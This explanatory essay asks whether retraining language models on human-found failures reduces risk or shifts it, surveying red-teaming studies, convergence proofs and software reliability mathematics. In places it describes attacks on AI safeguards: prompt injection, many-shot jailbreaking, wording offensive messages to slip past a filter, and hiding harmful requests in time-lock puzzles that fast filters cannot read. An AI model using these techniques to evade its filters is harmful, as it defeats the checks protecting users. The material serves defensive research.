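# Does Retraining on Human-Found Failures Make AI Models Safer or Move the Failures Elsewhere?

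## The find-and-retrain loop and the question it raises

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone malicious does. When the system is a machine-learning model, developers usually retrain it on the inputs that defeated it, give the new version to attackers and repeat. Researchers first ran this loop on small text classifiers, and in 2026 the largest AI companies use it to help defend their products. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or email to redirect the model that reads it), treats successful attacks as training data for the defender. It also reports that Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on a broad variety of attacks, because a model trained on hand-written ones may not withstand unfamiliar kinds.

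Retraining can stop an attack that somebody has already found, but its effect on undiscovered failures is less clear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) point out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working. Later changes to the model can also undo earlier protection. So the loop might reduce the number of failures, or it might leave the number about the same and change only which inputs cause them.

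### One round, step by step

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a filter that labels chat messages safe or offensive, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They hired online workers to write offensive messages that the filter would label safe. Workers were told to count a message as offensive if it would not be OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The filter labeled each message immediately, and workers had two tries for each point so that they could learn from its labels. For example, a worker might type "you are an idiot", see the filter flag it, and then try a less direct insult, "you have a perfect face for radio". If the filter labeled that one safe, the worker would score a point. Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful messages in each round.

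From here on, a message like this counts as a break only when other people confirm that the model failed. Dinan and colleagues relied on the writer's own judgement. Later projects mostly added a check, because a worker who earns a bonus for fooling the filter can submit something harmless and call it offensive, and retraining would then teach the filter to flag harmless messages. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the loop on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They showed each apparent error to two other people, called in a third to break ties, and discarded the example if the writer and the checkers still disagreed. In their first round, the model disagreed with the writer on about 30% of examples, but only 18% of examples were confirmed errors.

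The developer then retrains the filter on the confirmed breaks, usually together with the original training data and the breaks from all earlier rounds. Every message the workers wrote for Dinan and colleagues was offensive, and a filter trained only on offensive messages could score perfectly by flagging everything, so the researchers added nine safe messages for each offensive one. Developers keep old breaks in the training data so that later updates do not undo earlier repairs, a property called retention, but keeping them does not guarantee it. Majumdar and Chavan note that a defence can go back to failing a test that is still stored in a database.

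The retrained filter goes back to the workers for the next round. In Dinan and colleagues' version, a message then had to get past both the original filter and the newest one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty such rounds, at roughly one a day, and asked the question behind this approach: "what would happen if we kept going?"

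### From programming contests to crowdworkers

The loop comes from computer security. In 2015, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues ran programming contests with 116 teams, which they describe in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016). Some teams wrote a program to a specification, such as a tamper-proof log or a simulated cash machine. Others searched these programs for defects, which the builders then fixed. An automated check accepted a reported defect only if a reference program passed the test case and the team's program failed it.

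The repair stage of those contests also showed how many separate flaws lay behind the reports. Builders lost points once per flaw, however many test cases exposed it, so they had an incentive to show that a single fix resolved several test cases. In one contest, the breakers submitted 24,796 test cases, of which the reference program rejected 15,314. Builders resolved 2,252 of the remainder with 375 fixes, about six test cases per fix. A failure region is a set of inputs that fail for the same reason and that one good repair could fix together. In ordinary software, a programmer can read the patch and see where the region's edges are. Retraining a neural network changes many numerical weights at once and leaves no such record, so nobody can tell by inspection whether a repair fixed a whole region or only part of it.

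Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to language. Breakers took a sentence from a film review and changed it slightly, hoping that the system would judge only one version correctly. A crude system might recognise "I love this movie!" as praise but misjudge "I'm mad for this movie!" because of the word "mad". The contest had no repair stage. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside check. Dinan and colleagues restored the repair stage, replaced the expert teams with crowdworkers, and repeated the sequence.

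### Two hypotheses and a mixed case

On the hopeful view, each repair removes more failures than it creates. After retraining, the filter that let "a perfect face for radio" through gets better at catching backhanded compliments in general, so the workers have to look for another kind of failure. When they find one, the developer repairs that too, and the set of failures shrinks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) state the strongest form of this view in *Dynabench*, which describes a platform for running such loops. They write that biases in the model "will be fixed in the limit by annotators exploiting vulnerabilities", so long as developers keep testing on earlier rounds.

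On the opposing view, called failure migration, attackers find new failures as fast as retraining fixes old ones, so total risk falls little or not at all. This could happen in two ways. Retraining might cause new failures, as when a filter retrained to catch sarcasm starts to miss something it used to catch. Kiela and colleagues list a version of this, which they call cyclical "progress", among the risks to their own platform. Or retraining might cause no new failures, but the model might already have so many that fixing some barely reduces the total.

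Security researchers had already argued about how many undiscovered flaws software contains. Schneier (2014) argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the value of patching depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) explained in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw from six makes a program noticeably safer, while removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. The analogy with AI models is imperfect because a software patch typically fixes one defect, whereas one round of retraining can fix thousands of failing inputs at once, or make thousands of others fail. The value of retraining a model depends on the number and size of its failure regions, and on how much of a region each repair covers.

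The total number of failures may also shrink while the worst ones stay. Schneier held a similar view of software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes him as saying that flaws are plentiful but unevenly spread, and that removing the easily found ones still helps a great deal. The software tester Boris Beizer described a more pessimistic version, the "pesticide paradox", in a 1990 textbook passage that textarcana (2011) reposted in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. He wrote that every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the same method cannot find. *ARES* (2026), a system for automated attack and repair, fits the pattern in one respect, since a second round of attacks found far fewer failures and those left over were different in kind. Subtle failures need not be severe. But a determined attacker needs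 only one severe failure, and if some are also hard to find, the loop will reach them last.

### Why a falling fooling rate fits all of them

The fooling rate is the share of attackers' attempts that produce a confirmed break. A fall in this rate from round to round does not necessarily mean that the model is getting safer, though developers watch it more often than any other number and tend to draw that conclusion. To see why, suppose that people could send the filter 10,000 different offensive messages. Half are kinds that the hired workers think to try, such as sarcasm and insults without swear words. The other half are kinds that do not occur to them, such as replies that are offensive only in light of the previous message. The workers pick at random from the first half.

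| Round | Fooling rate | Failures where workers look | Failures elsewhere, if the set shrinks | Failures elsewhere, if failures migrate | Failures elsewhere, in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000, including 100 serious threats |
| 2 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000, including the same 100 threats |
| 3 | 10% | 500 | 500 | 3,500 | 500, including the same 100 threats |

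The developer sees only the first three columns, which are identical in all three cases. By round 3, the filter has 1,000 failures left if the set shrinks. If failures migrate, it has 4,000, the same number it started with. In the mixed case it also has 1,000 left, but every serious threat still gets through. Measuring the fooling rate more precisely would not distinguish the three cases, because they differ only in messages that the workers never send.

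The example assumes that workers keep trying familiar kinds of attack. If they instead found where the failures had moved, the rate at which they fooled the model would not fall. Real workers do some of both. After three rounds of single messages, Dinan and colleagues let their workers reply within a conversation, and the workers' success rate went back up. A flat rate is no easier to interpret than a falling one, because the workers may have become more skilled while the model improved.

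### The other measures

Kiela and colleagues call their version of the fooling rate the validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples that people wrote. They warn against comparing it across tasks, because the interfaces and the models under attack differ. Nie and colleagues say that even within a single project, a lower rate means a better model only if the annotators stay equally good and the passages equally difficult.

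Attempts per break counts how many tries an attacker needs before the model fails. Unlike a yes-or-no tally, it reflects the attacker's effort, but it also depends on the rules. Nie and colleagues let writers give up after five tries in the first round and after ten in later rounds, so the average could have risen even if the model had not changed. Minutes per break also includes the time spent thinking between tries. It measures how long the first person takes to find a break, but not how much less time others need to copy the same trick.

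Accuracy on the next round's breaks is the share of newly collected breaks that a given model handles correctly. It tests the model on material it has not trained on, but it covers only the breaks that attackers collected against one particular model.

The failure rate on ordinary inputs is the share of everyday messages that the filter gets wrong. It is the measure closest to most users' experience, and the one that would show whether retraining had made the filter worse at its normal job. It almost never detects rare failures, because a sample of ten thousand ordinary messages will probably not include a failure that occurs once in a million. Kiela and colleagues built their platform around attackers for this reason, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average case for systems that deal with people in critical settings.

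### Why a model scores zero on its own errors

Accuracy on collected breaks can make the loop look far more effective than it is. A message enters the test set only if the current filter got it wrong, so that filter will get everything in the test set wrong again, however good it is in general. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, observe that one could build such a test for any model that makes errors. In Adversarial NLI, for example, the first model scored 0% on the first round's test.

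The next version of the model will almost certainly do better on a test made of the previous version's failures, but that doesn't necessarily mean it fails less often. If two filters each miss 10% of offensive messages and their misses don't overlap, the first will score 0% and the second 100% on a test made of the first filter's errors. A test made of the second filter's errors would reverse the scores. Bowman and Dahl criticize leaderboards built this way for the same reason, since a new model can rank first by making different errors rather than fewer.

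Dinan and colleagues scored filters from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of offensive messages that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the messages collected in round 3, the filter that had been repaired twice scored 0.0, and the filter that had been repaired once scored 32.1. The filter repaired once therefore caught some offensive messages that the filter repaired twice missed, which means that the second repair introduced some failures as well as fixing others. The comparison doesn't show that the second repair made the filter worse overall, because the workers in that round had to get past the filter repaired twice and the original one, but not the one in between. The test also can't show how many failures the repair introduced or fixed, because it leaves out every message that the filter repaired twice caught.

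The effect is sometimes only partial. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues tested each attempt against a model picked at random from a group trained with different random seeds, so any one model could get some of the collected failures right. Accuracy was still about 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They took this to mean that writers had found weaknesses shared by that class of model rather than quirks of one copy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that two collections written against particular models were harder for every model they tested, with signs of an extra drop in performance for the targeted models. They were cautious about generalizing from so few collections.

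A fairer comparison would measure how much effort it takes attackers to break each of several models separately. Bowman and Dahl suggest contests roughly like this, alongside regular testing on examples not selected to defeat a particular model.

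## Mathematical models of finding and repairing failures

Whether a loop of finding and repairing failures reduces their number depends on whether attackers can reach every failure, whether the repairs work and whether they last. In October 2026, Majumdar and Chavan expressed these requirements as conditions in a mathematical model and proved that a loop meeting all of them eventually removes every failure. They checked the main proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so any doubt about applying the result to a real system is about whether the system meets the conditions.

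### A loop that finishes

In the model, X_t is the set of possible attacks against the system in round t. An attack may be a single prompt, a conversation, or a prompt with the documents and tools available to the system. D_t is the set of attacks that the current defence stops, and V_t = X_t \ D_t is the set of attacks that it misses. If a chat filter faces four possible insults, a, b, c and d, and catches only a and b, then V_t = {c, d}. Once the workers find c and the developer repairs it, only d is left.

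Suppose first that the set of possible attacks never changes and contains N of them. Majumdar and Chavan then need three conditions:

1. **Discovery:** in every round, testers have at least some fixed probability ε, greater than zero, of finding any given attack that still works.
2. **Repair:** the developer's next update stops every working attack that the testers found.
3. **Retention:** no later update undoes this protection.

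If an attack still works at the start of a round, the testers find it with probability at least ε, and the developer then repairs it. The attack therefore survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, two rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)², and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds need not be independent, because the discovery condition holds whatever happened earlier. The bound also requires retention, because a repaired attack could otherwise start working again.

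Now consider all N attacks, and let T be the number of rounds until none of them works. The loop is unfinished after t rounds exactly when at least one attack survives. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, and here each of the N probabilities is at most (1 − ε)^t. Therefore:

P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1. Adding up the bound over all rounds shows that the loop takes at most N/ε rounds on average.

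If each of 1,000 attacks has a 1% chance of being found per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of finding them all. A million attacks would need fewer than 1,700 rounds at the same 1% chance, whereas 1,000 attacks with a 0.1% chance would need about 9,900. The number of attacks therefore matters much less than how hard they are to find, if the chance of finding each one stays fixed. For a team of fixed size, that chance falls as the number of attacks grows, because testers would have to find an average of 10,000 attacks in the first round to have a 1% chance of finding each of a million.

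Researchers have also run far fewer rounds than this with human attackers. Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty. An attack with a 1% chance of being eliminated in each round could have an 82% chance of surviving all twenty.

Testers may also lose interest in a kind of attack over time. Majumdar and Chavan show that the attack will still be found and repaired eventually if the chances of finding it in all future rounds add up to infinity. For example, if testers have a 1/2 chance of finding it in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, they will find it eventually. If their chances fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is an even chance that they never find it.

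### When the set of attacks keeps growing

New versions of a model often accept longer inputs, which makes new attacks possible. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the forbidden behaviour until the model imitates them. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the set of attacks grow without limit and give each attack x its own chance of discovery, ε_x. Once an attack becomes possible, the probability that it still works k rounds later is at most (1 − ε_x)^k. The developer will eventually stop any given attack, but there may never be a time when every attack has stopped working.

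In their example, the possible attacks are x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, and the defence in round t stops the first t of them, so D_t = {x_1, ..., x_t}. The attack x_6 works in round 5 but fails in round 6, when x_7 still works. Every attack fails from some round onwards, but infinitely many others succeed in every round.

This is an exact example of failure migration. Each repair works permanently, but an attacker who can find the next attack on the list does as well in round 1,000 as in round 1. Ordinary users may still be much safer. Suppose that half of the harmful inputs they send by accident are x_1, a quarter are x_2, an eighth are x_3, and so on. After ten rounds, fewer than one in a thousand of those inputs still causes a failure. The residual failure rate, the probability that an input from a stated source causes a failure after all repairs so far, falls towards zero for these users.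 Worst-case reliability, how the system behaves on the worst input a determined attacker will reach, doesn't improve.

A real system has a maximum input length, so its set of attacks is finite, and Majumdar and Chavan prove that the loop finishes for any fixed limit. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could receive more than 10^469 different messages of 100 tokens. Most would be harmless nonsense, but even if only a tiny share were attacks, there would be too many to repair one at a time.

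### Repairing whole failure regions

In the model so far, each repair needs to stop only the attack that testers found. Majumdar and Chavan extend this model by dividing the attacks into m failure regions, which may overlap, and assuming that finding one working attack in a region leads to a repair of the whole region. If testers have a probability of at least η_i of finding a working attack in region i each round, the earlier argument applies to regions instead of single attacks. The probability that the loop is unfinished after t rounds is then at most the sum of (1 − η_i)^t over all the regions.

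Suppose a model has 1,000 failures and each attempt picks one at random, including those already repaired. If each repair fixes only one failure and k are left, an attempt finds an unrepaired one with probability k/1,000, so the next discovery takes 1,000/k attempts on average. Adding these averages from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 shows that finding all the failures takes about 7,485 attempts on average. If the failures instead form 20 regions of 50, and each repair fixes a whole region, the average is about 72.

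| Failures closed | Average attempts, one failure per repair | Average attempts, one region of 50 per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 693 | 13 |
| 90% | 2,298 | 42 |
| All but the last failure or region | 6,485 | 52 |
| All | 7,485 | 72 |

With single repairs, finding the last failure takes 1,000 attempts on average, more than finding the first 500 combined. A developer who stopped when discoveries became rare would therefore have removed most failures but not all. The discovery rate in this example is proportional to the number of failures left only because each attempt is equally likely to hit any failure. Real failures differ greatly in how easy they are to find.

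Majumdar and Chavan's proof still holds when some repairs fail, provided that a failed repair does not damage earlier protection. If each repair has an independent one-in-four chance of clearing its region, the average number of attempts needed to clear all 20 regions rises from 72 to about 288.

### Repairs that open new failures

Without retention, the loop may never finish. Suppose, as an illustration and not a published result, that each repair closes s failures on average and opens r new ones. The total changes by r − s per repair, so it shrinks only when s is greater than r. If there are 1,000 failures at the start, ten repairs that each close 50 and open 20 leave 700. If each repair closes 50 and opens 50, the total stays at 1,000 however long the loop runs, even if every break that the attackers reported has stopped working.

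Later repairs will probably close fewer failures, because fewer remain, but they may not open fewer. Suppose that each repair closes 5% of the remaining failures, old and new alike, and opens 20 new ones. The total then falls from 1,000 towards 400, the level at which each repair closes as many failures as it opens. After 50 repairs, about 446 failures remain, of which only 77 were there at the start. A developer who retested only the original 1,000 would conclude that failures had fallen by 92%, but the total would have fallen by only 55%.

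These totals also count every failure equally. A repair that fixes fifty rare failures and introduces one common one reduces the total but may make more conversations go wrong.

### Why later rounds can stop helping

Retraining can also leave in place a failure that attackers find in every round. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses datasets that are repeatedly extended with examples on which the current model fails. In the paper's basic setup, annotators find all of the current model's errors, in proportion to how common they are. The developer then trains the next model on a mixture of the original data and the errors from every round so far.

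If training fits this mixture perfectly, no model repeats an error that an earlier one made. Three rounds are then enough to eliminate errors if the developer uses the majority answer of the three models, because no two of them are wrong about the same input.

Real training leaves some errors in the mixture. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the error rate there is e, and the original data closely resemble the inputs of interest, a majority vote of the first three models is wrong on at most about 11e² of inputs, or 0.11% when e = 1%. They also prove that for some tasks and some sequences of models, the vote's error rate never falls below e²/8, or one input in 80,000 when e = 1%. Adding more rounds or weighting some rounds more than others doesn't lower this limit.

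Their proof constructs such a sequence. With e = 1% and all inputs equally common, each model is wrong on 0.25% of inputs. For the first 200 rounds, nearly all of these errors are new. But one in 200 errors is on a small set of inputs that every model gets wrong. In every round, annotators find that set and the developer adds it to the training data. The set makes up so little of the data that a model can get all of it wrong and still be within the permitted 1%. After 200 rounds, the models start repeating earlier errors.

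Each model in this sequence has the same error rate as the one before, and only the location of its errors changes. A vote among the models removes the errors that move, but a developer who deploys only the newest model doesn't get that benefit. The sequence violates two of Majumdar and Chavan's conditions because one set of failures survives every repair attempt and others eventually return.

The theorem shows only that a loop can stall. To see how often this happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on small photographs and 50 times on pairs of sentences. They kept only examples that an initial network had classified correctly, so a network of the same design could in principle classify them all correctly. The errors still levelled off above zero. The networks had at most about 120,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than any current language model.

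Training for low average error can leave a rare failure in place even when the training data contains examples of it, and this reason for stalling applies to language models as well as to the theory. But the theory does not predict that language models stop improving after three rounds. Its two bounds, 11e² and e²/8, differ by a factor of 88, so later rounds could still help considerably. Developers can also reduce e with larger models or more training. Giving extra weight to particular failures that keep surviving might remove them, an option the theory leaves out.

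Disagreement about the correct labels makes this worse. If 10% of inputs have effectively random labels, no model can get them consistently right, so they keep appearing as errors. With e = 1%, Shirali and colleagues' formula implies that these inputs make up at least 47% of the training mixture after one round. Discarding disputed breaks, as Nie and colleagues did, guards against this.

### Can a fixed set of safeguards stop every attack?

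*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in a journal in May 2026) argues that no fixed set of safeguards can prevent every failure. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev models a safeguard as a checker that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. The statement is "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts. Suppose a program searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which it finds a proof of the statement. For large n, this program is much shorter than n, because writing down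 n takes only about log₂ n bits. If it output a prompt, its own length would contradict the proof it had found. It therefore never finds a proof, even for the prompts where the statement is true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and it concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that rejected every message would still satisfy the theorem, but no attack would get through it. The proof of Vassilev's second theorem, for systems with limited input length, has a further gap, because the supposedly unprovable truth is false in one of its two cases.

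*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument that filters have limits. It requires a filter to let innocent prompts through, which rules out rejecting everything. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The language model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The result assumes that such puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

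In the find-and-retrain loop, an attack like this is harder to fix than to find. Testers who know the trick can produce as many examples as they like, and the developer can block each one, but no fast filter can block every such attack. To do that, the developer would have to change the model itself, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this could work.

Majumdar and Chavan reply to Vassilev that developers update their defences. In their numbered example, the defence is incomplete in every round, yet it eventually stops each attack. Vassilev also recommends searching for new attacks and updating the safeguards, so they disagree less than the theorems suggest. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) had already considered retraining, arguing that adding the unprovable statement to the system only produces a new system with another unprovable statement, however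 many times the process repeats. Vassilev describes adding more rules in the same way in a June 2026 release from NIST, the US standards agency where he works: "you're back to where you started".

Updating defences may make the remaining attacks too costly to find, even though it doesn't block them. Vassilev told NIST that the goal is for the cost of finding new exploits to exceed attackers' resources. Majumdar and Chavan model this with an attacker who decides how much effort to spend looking for a way in. The attacker gives up once the developer's rate of finding failures, multiplied by the rate of repairing exploited ones, reaches a threshold. Doubling the repair rate therefore halves the rate of discovery that the developer needs, while halving the attacker's costs doubles the threshold. They chose their numbers for illustration, so a particular developer can't use the model to work out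 how much testing is enough.

### Which conditions are realistic for a language model?

A developer can easily meet the repair condition for a single prompt by blocking it. Confirming that retraining has worked is harder, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt causes a failure one time in a hundred, a single retest will usually miss it. It takes about 300 retests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Repairing a whole region is even harder, because the region includes attacks that nobody has written down.

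Earlier repairs are less likely to last when the developer retrains the model, because training on new failures changes the weights those repairs rely on. Dinan and colleagues' second repair, for example, introduced some failures that the first had not. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a ten-round loop for training a guard, a model that blocks an AI agent's forbidden actions. As a precaution, each round mixes new attacks with saved examples from earlier rounds. When enough are available, it also includes harmless actions that the current guard wrongly blocked.

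Training on old cases doesn't guarantee that a model will still handle them correctly, so Majumdar and Chavan propose a stricter rule for input filters. Every new version must block all the stored attacks and allow all the stored harmless prompts, which a developer can check automatically before releasing an update. The rule guarantees correct behavior on the stored cases, but not on the rest of the failure regions they came from.

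The discovery condition is the hardest to justify. It requires testers to have some chance of finding every failure, including those exposed by kinds of attack they have never thought of. Combining automated tools, human attackers and user reports helps because each misses different failures, although a user's report usually arrives after the harm. But a developer can't check the condition by reviewing records of past successful attacks, because those records don't include attacks that no tester would ever try.

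## Long tails of rare failures

Some failures turn up within minutes, and others only after millions of people have used the system. When failures vary this much, the rate of new discoveries can fall a hundredfold while a third of the failure regions remain unfixed. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1990s while studying reliability growth, the fall in a program's failure rate as people test and fix it. They were studying ordinary programs, so their results apply only partly to retrained models.

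### How much risk is left after testing

Suppose a chat filter has N non-overlapping failure regions, and testers draw each message at random from the same source. Let p_i be the hit probability of region i, the chance that a single message falls in it. The developer repairs a whole region as soon as a message falls in it.

By the same reasoning as for Majumdar and Chavan's loop, region i is still open after t independent tests with probability (1 − p_i)^t. If it is, it adds p_i to the chance that the next message causes a failure. Its expected contribution is therefore p_i(1 − p_i)^t, and adding up all the regions gives:

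Expected residual failure rate after t tests = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^t

After 10,000 tests, regions of different sizes contribute as follows.

| Hit probability | Chance that the region is still open | Expected failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 0.045 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

Testers have almost certainly found the common failure, and the rarest one hardly ever causes trouble. The largest contribution comes from the region with a hit probability of 1 in 10,000, which has a good chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests and is still common enough to matter if it does. In general, p(1 − p)^t is largest when p = 1/(t + 1), or roughly 1/t, where it is always below 1/(e·t), with e about 2.718. All N regions together therefore contribute less than N/(e·t).

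Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this bound for hours of use instead of separate tests. To apply it, a developer needs to know how many failure regions there were at the start, but not how hard each one is to find. With 100 regions and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.37%, or one message in 272. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 37 million tests. The bound applies to the average over many possible runs of testing, so an unlucky developer could end up with a higher failure rate.

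### Why reliability grows slowly

A system reaches the bound only if all its regions have hit probabilities close to 1/t. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 regions have hit probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, another 20 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on down to 1 in 10 million.

| Tests so far | Regions still open | Residual failure rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.7% | none |
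| 1,000 | 75 | 0.87% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.087% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 35 | 0.0086% | 0.037% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 0.0008% | 0.0037% |

Between the 1,000th and the 100,000th test, the failure rate falls by 99%, but the number of open regions falls only from 75 to 35. The discovery rate also falls by 99%, because in this model every failure reveals a new region. A developer who assumed all failures were equally easy to find would conclude that fewer than one of the 75 regions was left.

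In this example, ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) argue in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* that large programs usually behave this way, with a failure rate of about k/t after an amount of testing t, for some constant k. As testers eliminate the common bugs, rarer ones with hit probabilities near 1/t become the main source of failures. If there are about as many bugs at each level of rarity, the failure rate stays close to k/t. In the table, k is about 8.7. This matches an engineering rule of thumb that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

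Brady and colleagues assume a program large enough for statistical arguments, random tests from an unchanging source, and a correct fix for every bug that causes a failure. They also assume far more tests than initial bugs and far fewer tests than possible inputs. Even under these assumptions, the prediction k/t is less certain than the upper limit N/(e·t). Bishop and Bloomfield show that if hit probabilities follow an exponential distribution, which includes relatively few very rare failures, ten times as much testing eventually cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold.

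Bishop and Bloomfield also compared their bound with records of real programs. In an experiment on three programs written to do the same job, with 31 faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a fault. In software for telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum that the bound allowed. But they had to guess the total number of faults in the exchange software by adding 50% to the number already known, which makes this a weaker test than predicting reliability from an estimate made before the software went into use.

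### IBM's rare faults

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software is the best-known evidence that faults differ this much. Adams traced customers' failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products and estimated how often a typical user would run into each fault. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) gives the averages across the nine products.

| How often one user meets a given fault | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
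|---|---|---|
| Once in about 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in about 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in about 50 to 500 years | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Once in about 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in about 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in about 1.6 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults but cause 53.7% of the failures. Fixing those faults would more than halve the failures a typical user sees and leave 98.6% of the faults in place. The products were very similar, and in each one the rarest class held between 31% and 35% of the faults.

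The percentage of faults that are rare is easy to confuse with the percentage of failures they cause. The rarest third of the faults causes less than 1% of the failures that a typical user sees, so testing could miss all of them and still prevent nearly every failure for that user. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, notes that a third of the reports concerned faults expected less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Ladkin infers that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but that limit applies to the number of faults.

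Rare faults occur far more often across all of a vendor's customers than for any single user. If a thousand customers run a program continuously, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running will affect one of them about every five years. An AI company serves far more people. At a hundred million messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a hundred failures a day.

Cobb and Mills concluded from Adams's data that testers should imitate ordinary use. They calculated that this would lengthen the average time between failures about 21 times as effectively as designing tests to cover every path through the program. Tests designed for coverage are as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. Imitating ordinary use is a good way to protect typical users, but an attacker can exploit a fault that those users would never encounter.

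### An attacker needs one failure, and the defender needs the same one

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the attacker's advantage with two characters. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him by finding the bugs first. The computer's large software system has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has source code, expert staff and help from allied governments, which give him the benefit of 10 million hours a year.

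With a million bugs to find, Paddy can expect to discover one in his 1,000 hours:

1,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

By the same calculation, Brian, who does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy, finds about 10,000 bugs in a year. That is 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. (Anderson's printed figures, 100,000 bugs and 10%, are ten times higher than these inputs give.) After ten years, Brian has about a 9.5% chance of having found any particular bug. By then Paddy can expect to know ten, and the chance that Brian has found all ten, as he must to keep Paddy out, is below one in ten billion.

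Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then the attacker needs only a hundred helpers to compensate. Developers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly, although Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience. Finally, one fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) eliminates a common type of memory error.

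The third escape matters most for retraining. Suppose Anderson's million bugs form failure regions of equal size, and finding one bug lets Brian fix its whole region. Paddy still needs about 1,000 hours to find a bug in the original system, but Brian is now much more likely to have already fixed that bug.

| Bugs removed by each fix | Chance that Brian has fixed Paddy's bug within a year |
|---|---|
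| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

So Anderson's conclusion depends on how many bugs a typical fix removes. A well-funded developer can get ahead of a lone attacker if retraining on one backhanded compliment fixes a thousand others, but the attacker keeps most of the advantage if it fixes only close paraphrases.

Anderson's example also treats all the bugs as equally hard to find. With the wide spread of failures in the earlier table, an attacker who searches the same way as the testers needs about 1,150 attempts to find a failure after the developer has run 10,000 tests, and about 127,000 after a million tests. More testing makes the attacker's job harder, roughly in proportion, but the attacker still needs only about an eighth or a ninth as many attempts as the developer has made.

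### Whose inputs the bound covers

All these calculations assume that users and attackers draw their inputs from the same source as the testers. If they don't, the formula needs two probabilities for each region. Let p_i be the chance that a tester's message hits region i, and q_i the chance that a user's message does. The users' expected failure rate is then Σ q_i(1 − p_i)^t, which weights the chance that each region stays open after t test messages by the chance that a user's message hits it.

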